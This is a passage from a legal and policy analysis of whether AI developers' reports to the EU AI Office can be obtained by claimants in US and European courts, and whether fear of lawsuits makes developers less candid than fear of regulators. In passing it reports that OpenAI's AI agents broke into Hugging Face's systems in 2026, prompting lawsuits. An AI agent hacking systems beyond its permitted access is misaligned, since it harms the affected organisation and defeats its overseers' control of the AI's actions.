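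| Case | What the other side wanted | What the Commission did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vitamins* (2002) | Companies' statements to the Commission and other authorities | Sent a letter, then asked the court to reconsider | Ordered |
| *Methionine* (2002) | A company's leniency application | Sent a letter and its brief from *Vitamins* | Refused |
| *Rubber Chemicals* (2007) | Communications under the leniency programme | Sent a letter | Refused |
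| *Flat Glass* (2009) | Papers a company had received from the Commission's file | Sent a letter, then asked to join the case | Ordered, after which the Commission asked the court to reconsider |
| *Payment Card* (2010) | The Commission's accusations against Visa and a recording of a MasterCard hearing | Filed a brief | Refused |
| *TFT-LCD* (2011) | The Commission's questions to Hitachi and the answers | Objected | Refused |
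| *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2017) | Other companies' submissions to the Commission | Sent a letter | Ordered |

The judges who refused relied mainly on comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another country's laws and interests. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court listed five factors for weighing comity against discovery. *In Re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (Zimmerman, 2007) applied them to Flexsys, a chemical company whose European affiliate had confessed to the Commission. The plaintiff, a Korean competitor called Kumho, claimed that Flexsys had conspired to keep it out of the American market.

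| Factor | *Rubber Chemicals* | The sample report |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the document to the case? | Not very, because the confession concerned Europe | Important, because it describes the assistant that injured the user |
| Is the request specific? | Yes | Yes, because it asks for one report |
| Did the information originate in the United States? | No | Probably, if American engineers ran the tests |
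| Can the claimant get the information elsewhere? | Mostly | Partly, from test records and emails |
| Whose national interests would suffer more? | The EU's | Uncertain |

Flexsys had already given Kumho its documents from the American investigation and the business records that its affiliate had sent to the Commission. The Commission had also published a 106-page decision. Magistrate Judge Zimmerman read the disputed documents privately and found no mention of Kumho, so withholding them did Kumho little harm.

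The Commission argued in its letter that companies would stop cooperating if American claimants could read what they wrote, and that producing the documents would conflict with Flexsys's duties under EU law. The judge accepted that disclosure could harm the Commission's work, without asking for evidence that disclosure had deterred anyone.

In *Vitamins*, the court ordered production even though the Commission had made a similar argument. Some of the information came from the United States, and the claimants couldn't get it elsewhere. The judge also doubted that disclosure would do much harm, partly because of expert testimony. Hausfeld adds that the companies had made their statements voluntarily and hadn't shown that the authorities expressly promised secrecy.

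The Commission then tried to rely on a privilege that protects law enforcement investigations. The court replied that an authority can't use this privilege to protect documents that someone else holds. The outcome was different in 2010, when shareholders of the chipmaker Micron asked the US Justice Department for notes it held of its interviews with the company's staff. Miller and colleagues report that the court in that case refused because disclosure would damage the department's leniency programme.

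*Payment Card* gives only limited support for secrecy, because the Commission itself had created both of the disputed items. After the Commission intervened, District Judge John Gleeson reversed a magistrate judge's order to produce them. But he said the claimants could still have Visa's and MasterCard's business documents, including those sent to the Commission, according to *US Court Rules That Confidential European Commission Documents Are Not Discoverable* (2010), a memo by Cleary Gottlieb, which represented the Commission.

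The last two cases in the table most resemble the AI Office's requests of autumn 2026, because both involved companies' answers to the Commission's questions. In *TFT-LCD*, the court protected Hitachi's answers while investigations continued. The claimants already had about seven million other documents.

In *Qualcomm*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the chipmaker and held copies of what other companies had told the European Commission. The court doubted that comity applied at all to documents held by an American agency. It considered the European Commission's concerns valid but not legally persuasive, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017). Shearman and Sterling note that the European Commission's letter didn't explain how disclosure would directly conflict with a specific law.

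These are all trial court decisions, so other judges don't have to follow them. In *The E.U. Leniency Program and U.S. Civil Discovery Rules* (2008), Grasso discussed *Rubber Chemicals* and warned that inconsistent rulings could themselves discourage companies from confessing. The Commission had already partly solved the problem by letting companies confess orally, which leaves claimants with fewer documents to demand.

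### Could the AI Office make the same objection?

The AI Office could ask American courts to refuse discovery. Hausfeld concludes that judges are most likely to refuse when the foreign authority specifically objects and can cite a law or an express promise of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act is such a law, and because it also covers voluntary disclosures, it would help developers avoid the result in *Vitamins*. The AI Office could also argue, as the Commission did in *Flat Glass*, that companies that cooperate shouldn't be worse off in court than those that refuse.

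The user would have good answers. Article 78 doesn't bind the developer, so obeying an American order would not violate it. The AI Office would also have to explain why a Californian shouldn't see a document that a German could obtain under the Product Liability Directive. The Commission has a better explanation in cartel cases, because EU law now forbids European courts to order the disclosure of leniency statements.

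The sample report also differs from a confession in ways that matter under the five factors. The cartel member's confession in *Rubber Chemicals* described a European conspiracy, while the report describes a product that people use in both Europe and the United States. An American developer may have written most of the report in San Francisco. No investigation was under way when the developer submitted the report, so the AI Office would find it harder to argue that disclosure would interfere with one.

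The AI Office's best argument would be that the test conversations and emails make the report unnecessary, much as the developer could argue in a German court. A judge might well accept this for the test figures. The argument is less convincing for the engineers' frank view of the cause if they wrote that down only in the report.

Even when the emails contain the same information, the report proves what the developer told the AI Office and what it left out. The user would want to use it to show that the developer had hidden the danger. A candid developer might itself produce the report to show a jury that it had hidden nothing.

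The US government may soon receive incident reports as well. In October 2026, White House officials told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional", but they hadn't explained how they would enforce this (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). If a developer sent the same report to US and EU authorities, a claimant could cite *Qualcomm*. But the American copy might make the European one unnecessary, as the Justice Department's documents did in *Rubber Chemicals*.

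### What happens if the developer gives a regulator its lawyers' advice?

American law lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but the company normally loses this privilege if it shows them to an outsider. Selective waiver is the idea that a company can show privileged documents to a regulator and still withhold them from everyone else.

The federal appeals court in St. Louis accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate whether the company had paid bribes, and gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had subpoenaed it. The court let Diversified withhold the report from a company that was suing it. The judges feared that companies might otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

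Nearly every other federal appeals court that has considered selective waiver has rejected it. Two of these cases show how little a promise of secrecy may help:

- In *In re Qwest* (2006), a telephone company gave the Justice Department and the SEC about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under written confidentiality agreements. Its shareholders then sued and asked for the same pages. The appeals court in Denver ordered Qwest to produce them, noting that it had cooperated without any assurance that courts would accept selective waiver.
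- *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer asked prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files, and gave them the files after they issued a subpoena and promised not to share them with outsiders. The appeals court for the western states, including California, held that he had lost the privilege. The subpoena didn't help him because he had asked for the investigation and hadn't tried to withhold anything.

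California's state courts look more closely at whether the company had a choice about sharing the documents. In 2004, a state appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson had given up its privilege by sharing its lawyers' report with the SEC and prosecutors. In 2008, another held that energy companies had kept their privilege because they shared documents under heavy pressure from federal investigators. A developer pressured into sharing documents could therefore keep its privilege in a state court in San Francisco but lose it in a federal court there.

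The sample report isn't legal advice, so the question of privilege is more likely to arise after the injury, when lawyers help write the root cause analysis. If the developer volunteers the lawyers' memo to the AI Office, an American claimant can probably get it too. A cautious developer would send a separate account of the facts and keep the legal advice to itself, and the AI Office would lose little.

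The developer has a stronger claim to privilege if the AI Office compels it to hand over the memo, since American courts generally don't treat forced disclosure as a waiver. In competition cases, the EU protects advice only from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, so the Commission could demand an American company's memo from a California lawyer. It is unclear whether the AI Office would follow the same rule. Either way, the developer should object before complying, because the lawyer in *Pacific Pictures* lost partly by not doing so.

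### Can a European claimant use American discovery?

A European who sues at home can ask an American court for help under Section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code. The section lets a federal court order anyone who lives or is found in its district to provide evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. Any "interested person" can apply, but the court can refuse.

The leading case is *Intel v. AMD* (2004). AMD had complained to the European Commission that Intel, a rival chipmaker, was breaking competition law. It wanted to give the Commission documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit, and the Commission had declined to ask for them. The Supreme Court ruled that the law allowed AMD's request. It made three points that could help the injured user:

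- The foreign case doesn't have to have started, as long as it is "within reasonable contemplation".
- The applicant doesn't have to show that the foreign court could order the same evidence.
- Someone who isn't formally a party to the foreign proceeding can still be an interested person.

The Supreme Court also said that before using this power, judges should consider whether the foreign court could order the evidence itself and whether it would welcome American help. They should also consider whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on evidence, and whether the request is too intrusive. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that it didn't want the documents. When the case went back, the trial judge used these factors to refuse AMD's request entirely.

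American courts have found it easier to help German courts. In 2011, the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed a decision denying discovery to Heraeus Kulzer, a German company that was suing the American manufacturer Biomet in Germany for using its trade secrets. The court noted that a party can obtain much less evidence under German procedure than under American procedure.

For the German user in the sample case, the main advantage of Section 1782 is that, unlike Article 9 of the directive, it might let the user see the report before suing. The developer would reply that a German court can now order disclosure of the report once the case begins. That reply is weaker if the user plans to sue only the Irish subsidiary and the American parent holds the report. The user would also need to pay an American lawyer and couldn't use Section 1782 to get privileged documents.

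A journalist can't use this route just to publish the report, because the evidence must be for use in a foreign proceeding.

### What have claimants asked AI developers for so far?

The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 have relied mainly on users' conversations and on what developers published. Press accounts don't mention requests for what developers submitted to the AI Office or other safety regulators. This is weak evidence that nobody has made such a request, because lawyers exchange discovery requests privately and many of the cases are new.

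**Deaths and mental health.** In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They quoted his conversations in their complaint and later amended it to cite OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behavior. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more lawsuits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

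The same week, eight states sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of misleading users about its chatbot's safety. Model Reports would be useful evidence for that claim, because the states could compare what OpenAI told regulators with what it told customers.

**The Hugging Face intrusion** has led to at least two lawsuits in California, neither filed by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September 2026, accusing it of breaking the state's anti-hacking law. The group wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test, so an opponent has already used what the company disclosed. OpenAI says the case has no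 merit.

The group has to show what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers acted with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's statements to the Commission in July could help settle that question, so the group has a reason to ask for them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the other lawsuit in November. Bonta says OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public about its safety practices (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for problems that other companies share.

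Investors have often been the ones to demand what a company told the authorities, as in *Qwest* and the Micron case. It is unclear whether any have yet asked an AI developer for its submissions to a safety regulator. In federal securities cases, they usually can't start discovery until the judge has refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so they need enough public evidence to get that far without the documents.

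The broadest known demand comes from a regulator, the FTC. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The source didn't mention submissions to other regulators, but a report to the AI Office about a security incident seems to fit the description.

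If the companies give the FTC those reports, other claimants may find them easier to request. Lawyers often ask a defendant for everything it has given a government investigator, since the company has already collected it. Some judges reject such requests as too broad and make the claimant explain why each kind of document is relevant.

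## Do litigants deter candor more than regulators do?

Litigants probably deter candor more than regulators do when disclosure is voluntary, especially in the United States. When EU law requires a developer to answer, the AI Office's power to fine the developer probably matters more. Almost all the evidence comes from other industries, and some of it suggests that the threat of lawsuits makes companies more open.

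### What exactly is the claim?

Suppose no claimant could ever obtain or use the engineers' frank view of the cause in the sample report, but the AI Office could still act on it. Now suppose instead that claimants could use it, but the AI Office could not fine the developer or restrict its model because of it. If the developer would be more willing to include that view in the first case than in the second, litigants deter candor more than the regulator does.

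The AI Office can punish a developer for a hazard that the developer reports, which discourages candor, but it can also punish the developer for hiding the hazard, which encourages candor. A very large fine might therefore make companies tell the regulator more, so comparing the size of damages and fines is not enough to show whether litigants deter candor more than regulators do.

The claim rests on four premises, and some are better than others.

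The first is that a developer can't know in advance who will sue, or how many people will. It can negotiate with the AI Office, because the AI Act lets the Commission accept a developer's promise to reduce a risk, make the promise binding and close the matter. Nobody can make a similar deal on behalf of users who haven't been injured yet. The number of claimants is less of an obstacle, because most lawsuits end in a settlement, and an American class settlement binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out.

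Damages are also uncapped. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let countries limit a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. The revised directive doesn't allow such limits. In the United States, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but the total can still be very large if thousands of people are injured.

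Documents and the right to sue can both last for years. An email that satisfied an official in 2027 could be used as evidence in court in 2036, when nobody remembers why an engineer wrote it. Regulators keep files too, but an official who has dealt with the developer all that time is more likely than a jury to know the context.

The last premise is that lawyers control what a company writes down, and that they think about lawsuits. Cybersecurity research supports this premise well, at least for what companies write after something has gone wrong.

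### Are damages larger than the fines?

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The first three amounts below are legal maximums, and the rest come from settlements.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest possible fine, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million |
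| Largest possible fine, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million |
| Largest possible fine, turnover of €50 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Typical (median) settlement in US lawsuits over earnings disclosures, 2001–2015 | $9.5 million |
| Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries | $1.5 billion |
| Bayer's 2020 settlement plan for claims that its weedkiller Roundup caused cancer | Up to $10.9 billion |

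None of these settlements closely matches the sample case. Anthropic's settlement was over copyright, where American law sets damages for each work, and Bayer's covered tens of thousands of people. Megan Garcia's settlement with Character.AI would be a better comparison, but the parties did not publish the amount.

Going by the figures, the number of claimants seems to matter more than the size of each claim. One injured user in Germany could hardly cost a large developer as much as the maximum fine. German courts rarely award more than about €1 million for pain and suffering, although lifelong care can cost several times that. Thousands of American claimants could easily cost the developer more than the maximum fine.

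The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose €2 billion in sales during a year off the market, nearly seven times its maximum fine. That risk gives the developer a strong reason to keep the AI Office's trust, but it could also discourage the developer from telling the AI Office about a hazard that might justify a withdrawal.

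A threat also has to be believable. When the Commission's powers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate and has not yet fined a developer of these models. Claimants' lawyers far outnumber the unit's staff and have a direct financial reason to look for hidden hazards. But insurance can often cover damages, while many countries prohibit insurance against fines.

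If the fine were €300 million instead of the invented €15 million, the earlier formula would make disclosing the facts less costly than withholding them, even if they were unlikely to surface. But this still holds only if the law required the developer to disclose them.

### What happened when cartel victims could sue more easily?

Cartels offer an unusually direct test of whether litigants deter candor. Leniency protects the first member to confess from fines but not from its customers' claims, so if those claims deter confession, a change in the law on damages should visibly affect how many companies confess.

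The EU adopted its Damages Directive in 2014 to help cartel victims claim compensation, and gave member countries until the end of 2016 to put it into national law. Claims were already becoming more common. Mondaq's *The EC leniency programme hamstrung by private litigation* counts 18 private damages actions in Europe in January 2009 and 70 in October 2016. Confessions fell over roughly the same period. The Commission received 46 leniency applications in 2014 and 18 in 2017, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), written for the OECD, reports that applications fell by 60% across Europe between 2015 and 2021.

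Many competition lawyers blame the lawsuits. Ysewyn and Kahmann (2018), in *The decline and fall of the leniency programme in Europe*, warned that companies may now be better off keeping quiet than confessing and facing years of litigation. A company's potential liability in court can be far larger than the fine it avoids, according to Linklaters' *Leniency is back but can it keep pace with a shifting enforcement reality*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2021 that the growth in damages claims might deter applicants (quoted in Linklaters' *The European Commission pleads for leniency, but does it convince potential applicants?*). Lapenta explains that victims can also sue companies that confess before they can sue the others, because companies that confess rarely appeal and the decision against them becomes final first.

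But confessions also fell where the law on damages had not changed. The United States has allowed cartel victims to sue for decades, and Competition Policy International (2022) describes a similarly stark decline there. In Europe, the timing of the declines doesn't consistently match the new laws either. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently introduced private claims. In some, confessions began to fall before the new law, and in others they fell briefly and then rose.

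The later recovery is even harder to explain. Chaining together the yearly changes that the OECD published for cartel authorities outside the United States gives this picture, with 2015 set at 100:

| Year | Leniency applications |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2017 | 75 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 67 |
| 2020 | 36 |
| 2021 | 41 |
| 2022 | 50 |
| 2023 | 79 |
| 2024 | 63 |

The pandemic accounts for part of the fall in 2020, since officials could hardly search offices and companies had less reason to fear being caught. But applications were already a third lower in 2019. They then nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, although victims could sue just as easily as before. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016. Competition Law Insight points out that European courts seldom awarded cartel damages while applications were falling, and that awards became much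 more common just as applications recovered. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lawsuits deterred applications, although companies may have reacted to the prospect of lawsuits before the courts awarded anything.

Lapenta lists several other explanations. Large fines may have discouraged companies from forming cartels. Applying in many countries at once is expensive, and a confession in one country can expose managers to criminal charges in another. Authorities may also have relied so heavily on confessions that they neglected their own investigations, which left companies less afraid of being caught and so less willing to confess.

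Bodnar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect in a laboratory, where participants played the owners of three competing firms and chose whether to fix prices and whether to confess. Lapenta reports that confessions fell notably when victims could claim damages, but the fall was not statistically significant. Lai used a mathematical model and found that private claims discourage confession when the law makes it as easy to sue a company that confessed as one that was caught, but can encourage it when the law favors companies that confess.

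Private claims probably discouraged some cartel members from confessing, which Lapenta describes as the dominant view, but the figures can't show how many. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, which matters for the sample report. EU courts can't order a cartel member to hand over its confession, so it mainly fears having to pay damages. A developer has to worry about both damages and disclosure. It also gets no immunity from the AI Office, so it still has reason to fear the regulator, unlike the first cartel member to confess.

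### Do companies tell investors more when shareholders can't sue?

Studies of American shareholder lawsuits can better separate the fear of litigants from the fear of regulators, because judges and legislators have several times made it harder to sue while leaving the regulator's powers unchanged. However, the studies' findings conflict.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor, which generally protects a company from lawsuits over a mistaken forecast if the company gave suitable warnings with it. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and drug companies. After the Act, more of them published sales and earnings forecasts, and they published more forecasts on average. The increase was largest among companies at the greatest risk of a lawsuit, and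 the forecasts did not become less accurate. In an early report on the Act, SEC staff had found companies reluctant to say much more than before, but thought it was too soon for firm conclusions.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, used a different change in the law. In a derivative lawsuit, a shareholder sues a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began to require shareholders to ask the board's permission first, and boards usually refuse because their own members are among the people accused. The researchers compared companies in states that changed the law with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. They used three measures:

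- the number of earnings forecasts (30,873 yearly observations of companies)
- the length of managers' discussion of results in annual reports (19,413)
- the number of optional filings about company news (39,055)

All three increased when suing became harder. Companies published more bad news as well as more good news, so the increase wasn't just self-promotion. It came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of being sued.

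The finding depends on the new laws having reduced that risk. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, describes how she, Donelson and two other colleagues checked this against lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant fall in derivative lawsuits. Managers might still have believed they were safer, so the team also tested for changes in disclosure. They found some, but the results often disappeared after small changes to the method, and several of the shifts had begun before the laws passed. The study by Bourveau and colleagues is therefore much weaker support for the deterrence claim than it first appears, though these results don't prove its finding wrong.

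*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 class actions over disclosure from 1996 to 2005 and found that companies told investors less after being sued. But companies sued over their earnings announcements between 2001 and 2015 later gave fewer forecasts of good news and more and earlier warnings of bad news.

In a 1994 paper on 93 NASDAQ-listed companies from 1981 to 1990, Skinner found that companies warned investors early of very bad earnings news about 25% of the time, but announced very good news early only 6% of the time. His explanation was that shareholders sue after a sudden fall in the share price, so managers reveal bad news early to protect themselves.

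In his next study, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, Skinner (1997) found that early disclosure was more common in the quarters that led to lawsuits. Although this seemed to contradict the theory, he attributed it to the news itself, because worse news makes managers more likely to warn and shareholders more likely to sue. When a lawsuit did follow, an early warning seemed to reduce the cost of settling it.

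The best evidence for Skinner's side comes from a 1999 federal appeals court ruling that made shareholder lawsuits harder to win in California and eight other western states than elsewhere. Houston and colleagues matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones in other states. Before the ruling, the two groups published about the same number of earnings forecasts. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). When the Supreme Court largely removed the difference between the appeals courts in 2007, the western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again. An unrelated trend is unlikely to have caused both changes.

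What the lawsuits were about helps reconcile these results. A company has a reason to say less if it fears being sued over a mistaken statement, but more if it fears being sued over its silence. Robinson, Skinner and Wang, who study companies' sustainability disclosures, conclude that each fear dominates in different circumstances.

An AI developer's position differs from both. Its engineers' frank view of the cause could hurt it in court by being right rather than by proving mistaken. And an injured user can't claim damages just because the developer told the AI Office too little, so the user's lawsuit gives the developer little of the incentive that Skinner describes. Investors' lawsuits might provide that incentive if the developer has shareholders who could complain that it hid a serious hazard from them. All these studies also concern what companies told the public, and a developer may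 be more open with a regulator that has promised confidentiality.

### Why lawyers discourage written findings after a cyberattack

The closest parallel to a root cause analysis is the report that outside investigators write after hackers break into a company. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to.

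The usual reason was fear that a claimant would get hold of it. American courts had recently ordered several companies, including the bank Capital One in 2020, to hand over reports that the companies thought were privileged. One lawyer estimated that about three-quarters of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterward. Another lawyer preferred to be able to tell the other side, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." The advice has not changed much since. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports a recommendation from two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig that companies assume privilege won't protect what they say to investigators.

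Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One told them to use no adjectives or adverbs, and a former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing about whether to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers didn't want written recommendations, because a claimant could later ask why the company had followed only three of nine.

The worst failures were the least likely to get a full report. Some lawyers asked for one only when the company had defended itself well or a lawsuit was unlikely. If AI developers behaved the same way, the AI Office would receive its most careful analysis for the least important incidents.

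Lawyers routinely refused to give regulators written material about an attack. Sharing a privileged document with officials can end the privilege, so a lawyer who was willing to inform the regulator might still withhold the document to keep it from claimants. This is the best evidence that fear of litigants can reduce what a regulator receives, even when the company doesn't fear the regulator.

The effect was much weaker before an attack. Lawyers knew privilege would seldom cover routine security tests, and some softened the language of the results or kept a bad report in draft form. But most interviewees thought companies would keep testing anyway, because preventing an attack mattered far more than avoiding an awkward document. The sample report's test figures are like these routine security tests, and its root cause analysis is like a report written after an attack. So the developer would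 probably run the 1,000 test conversations whatever its lawyers thought, but it might be very careful about what it wrote after the injury.

Legal duties to document findings also made some difference. Some lawyers asked for a full report when a client's regulators were likely to examine its response closely. One said that European data protection law and American health privacy law often required a company to record its findings, so the lawyer prepared a separate document to meet those requirements. The regulator might therefore receive that document rather than the investigators' own account.

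Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They found many of the lawyers they interviewed through insurers' lists, and those who handled large numbers of cases for insurers were especially likely to oppose written reports. Some people suspected that lawyers exaggerated the importance of privilege because it kept them in charge of the investigation. The researchers checked their findings with the interviewees, who suggested only minor changes. The study is persuasive about how lawyers behave, but it can't show how much more companies would write if lawsuits disappeared.

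### What happened when hospitals admitted their mistakes

Doctors have long said that they would admit more errors if patients couldn't sue. Some American hospitals have tried admitting errors anyway. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about harmful errors, apologising and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. In a 2010 study, Kachalia and colleagues compared its records from before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The health system also paid less in compensation and legal costs.

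The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. A 2018 study of Massachusetts hospitals by some of the same researchers included comparison hospitals and had less dramatic results. Some hospitals that adopted a similar programme saw better trends in claims or legal costs, and none did worse. Candor at least doesn't seem to have caused the large increase in lawsuits that hospitals feared.

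A 2006 survey casts doubt on the idea that the threat of lawsuits deters candor. Gallagher and colleagues asked more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada about disclosing errors. Canadian doctors are much less likely to be sued, but the two groups' attitudes were similar. Doctors who thought a lawsuit was more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. The researchers suggested that the culture of medicine might be a bigger obstacle than the law. Doctors may describe themselves as more honest than they are, though.

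Hospitals can speak privately to the one person they have harmed and offer that person money, which AI developers mostly can't do. A developer's report to the AI Office goes to an official and describes a hazard that may affect millions of people, without offering them compensation. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence about apologising to an injured user than about candor toward the AI Office.

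### Is there any direct evidence from AI developers?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers tell regulators less when claimants are more likely to obtain the information. The little indirect evidence available comes from lobbying, statements and a few incidents.

Developers and industry groups have shown concern about legal risk. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. Those uncertainties could include claims by litigants, but Meta did not say so. The Code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which suggests that someone raised the issue during drafting. The German industry groups objected to the new disclosure rules mainly because of procedure and cost, not because companies might be less open with regulators.

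Staff have pointed to motives other than fear of lawsuits. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that not all AI companies could be relied on to share information about risks voluntarily. They blamed strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, weak legal duties to inform governments, and confidentiality agreements that kept employees quiet. These complaints are at least as consistent with fear of regulation or bad publicity as with fear of lawsuits.

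European officials and politicians complain mostly about access. Nothing public suggests that fear of claimants caused the long delay in giving the AI Office access to Anthropic's Mythos model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. The Commission says it already knew about the break-in, so the complaint may be true only of the Parliament. In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute about AI liability for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. She describes a European debate about who should pay for accidents and whether the AI Act is enough, not about whether lawsuits make developers secretive.

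The events of summer 2026 are the closest thing to a test, and they are slight evidence against the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic told both the Commission and the public about their models' intrusions even though lawsuits were foreseeable. But the companies may have expected the victims to reveal the intrusions anyway, in which case silence would have gained them little. The lawsuit that quoted OpenAI's own account could have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious, which might explain why the AI Office found the company's documents insufficient. But the office also found Anthropic's documents insufficient, and both sets may have lacked detail from the start.

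The AI Office could collect much better evidence, because Model Reports follow a common outline and developers update them regularly. Officials could compare how much each developer writes about causes before and after the first European court orders one to disclose its report. They could also check whether reports become vaguer for models that power consumer products, where injured users are likely to sue, than for models sold only to businesses. Outsiders can't do this research because they can't see the reports.

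### Why the two fears are hard to separate

A regulator's finding often helps claimants, so a company that seems to fear the regulator may really fear the lawsuits that would follow. Under European competition law, for example, national courts can't contradict a Commission decision that a cartel existed, so customers who sue only need to prove that it harmed them and by how much.

The connection is looser for AI, but it exists. If the sample report led the AI Office to issue a warning, the warning would carry weight in court and tell more users that they might have a claim. Suppose the developer expects a €5 million fine and, after the publicity, 200 claims averaging €100,000, or €20 million in total. Both the fine and the claims would result from a single decision to report the hazard, so a researcher who saw the developer stay silent could not tell which had deterred it.

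The AI Office can also learn from a lawsuit what a developer did not tell it. A developer that hides a hazard to avoid damages may therefore be fined for hiding it.

The studies of shareholder lawsuits are useful despite their distance from AI because judges and legislators changed only the threat of private lawsuits, while the SEC's powers stayed the same. In the cybersecurity interviews, by contrast, the lawyers wanted to keep damaging reports from claimants, regulators and the press, and usually mentioned claimants first. They may do that because claimants are the greater danger, or because privilege is the tool they know best.

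### Which fear matters more for an AI developer?

The answer seems to depend on whether the law requires the disclosure and where the developer expects people to sue, though the evidence is limited.

| Decision | In Europe | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to make a compulsory disclosure | The regulator probably matters more | Uncertain |
| Whether to volunteer more than the law requires | Litigants probably matter slightly more | Litigants probably matter more |
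| What to write down at all | Litigants probably matter more | Litigants almost certainly matter more |

When disclosure is compulsory in Europe, the AI Office can fine a developer for refusing to answer or for giving a misleading answer, and it will often know enough to recognize a misleading one. Avoiding lawsuits is not worth the risk of a fine unless the hazard is very serious and very well hidden. Fear of litigants will therefore affect how a developer words its reports more than whether it reports. The developer would send a serious incident report on time, but its lawyers would probably remove any speculation.

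American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation, which a large developer could consider minor compared with a jury's award. But lying to federal officials is a crime, and a jury that learned of a concealed report could award punitive damages. An American developer therefore has good reason to make its compulsory reports truthful, but less reason to make them complete.

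A developer faces no fine for withholding a voluntary disclosure, so even a modest risk of damages can persuade it to stay silent. In Europe, disclosure probably adds little to that risk, because the engineers' frank views would help a product liability claim less than they would help an American claim for punitive damages. A developer that values its relationship with the AI Office might reasonably accept the added risk.

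The threat of litigation affects what engineers write down more than any other decision, because discovery can reach drafts and emails that no regulator asked for. The cybersecurity interviews are strong evidence of this effect after an incident, but only weak evidence of it during routine testing. This effect also harms the regulator most, because the AI Office's power to demand withheld documents doesn't help if nobody wrote them.

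The division between Europe and the United States may matter less in practice than in law. A developer in San Francisco has one set of engineering notes, which it uses both in American lawsuits and in its reports to the AI Office. If its lawyers tell engineers not to speculate in writing about why the assistant encouraged self-harm, because a Californian jury might read it, the Model Report sent to Brussels will lack that explanation too, even if Europe protects the report completely from its own courts.

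## What protections could be added, and what would they cost claimants and the public?

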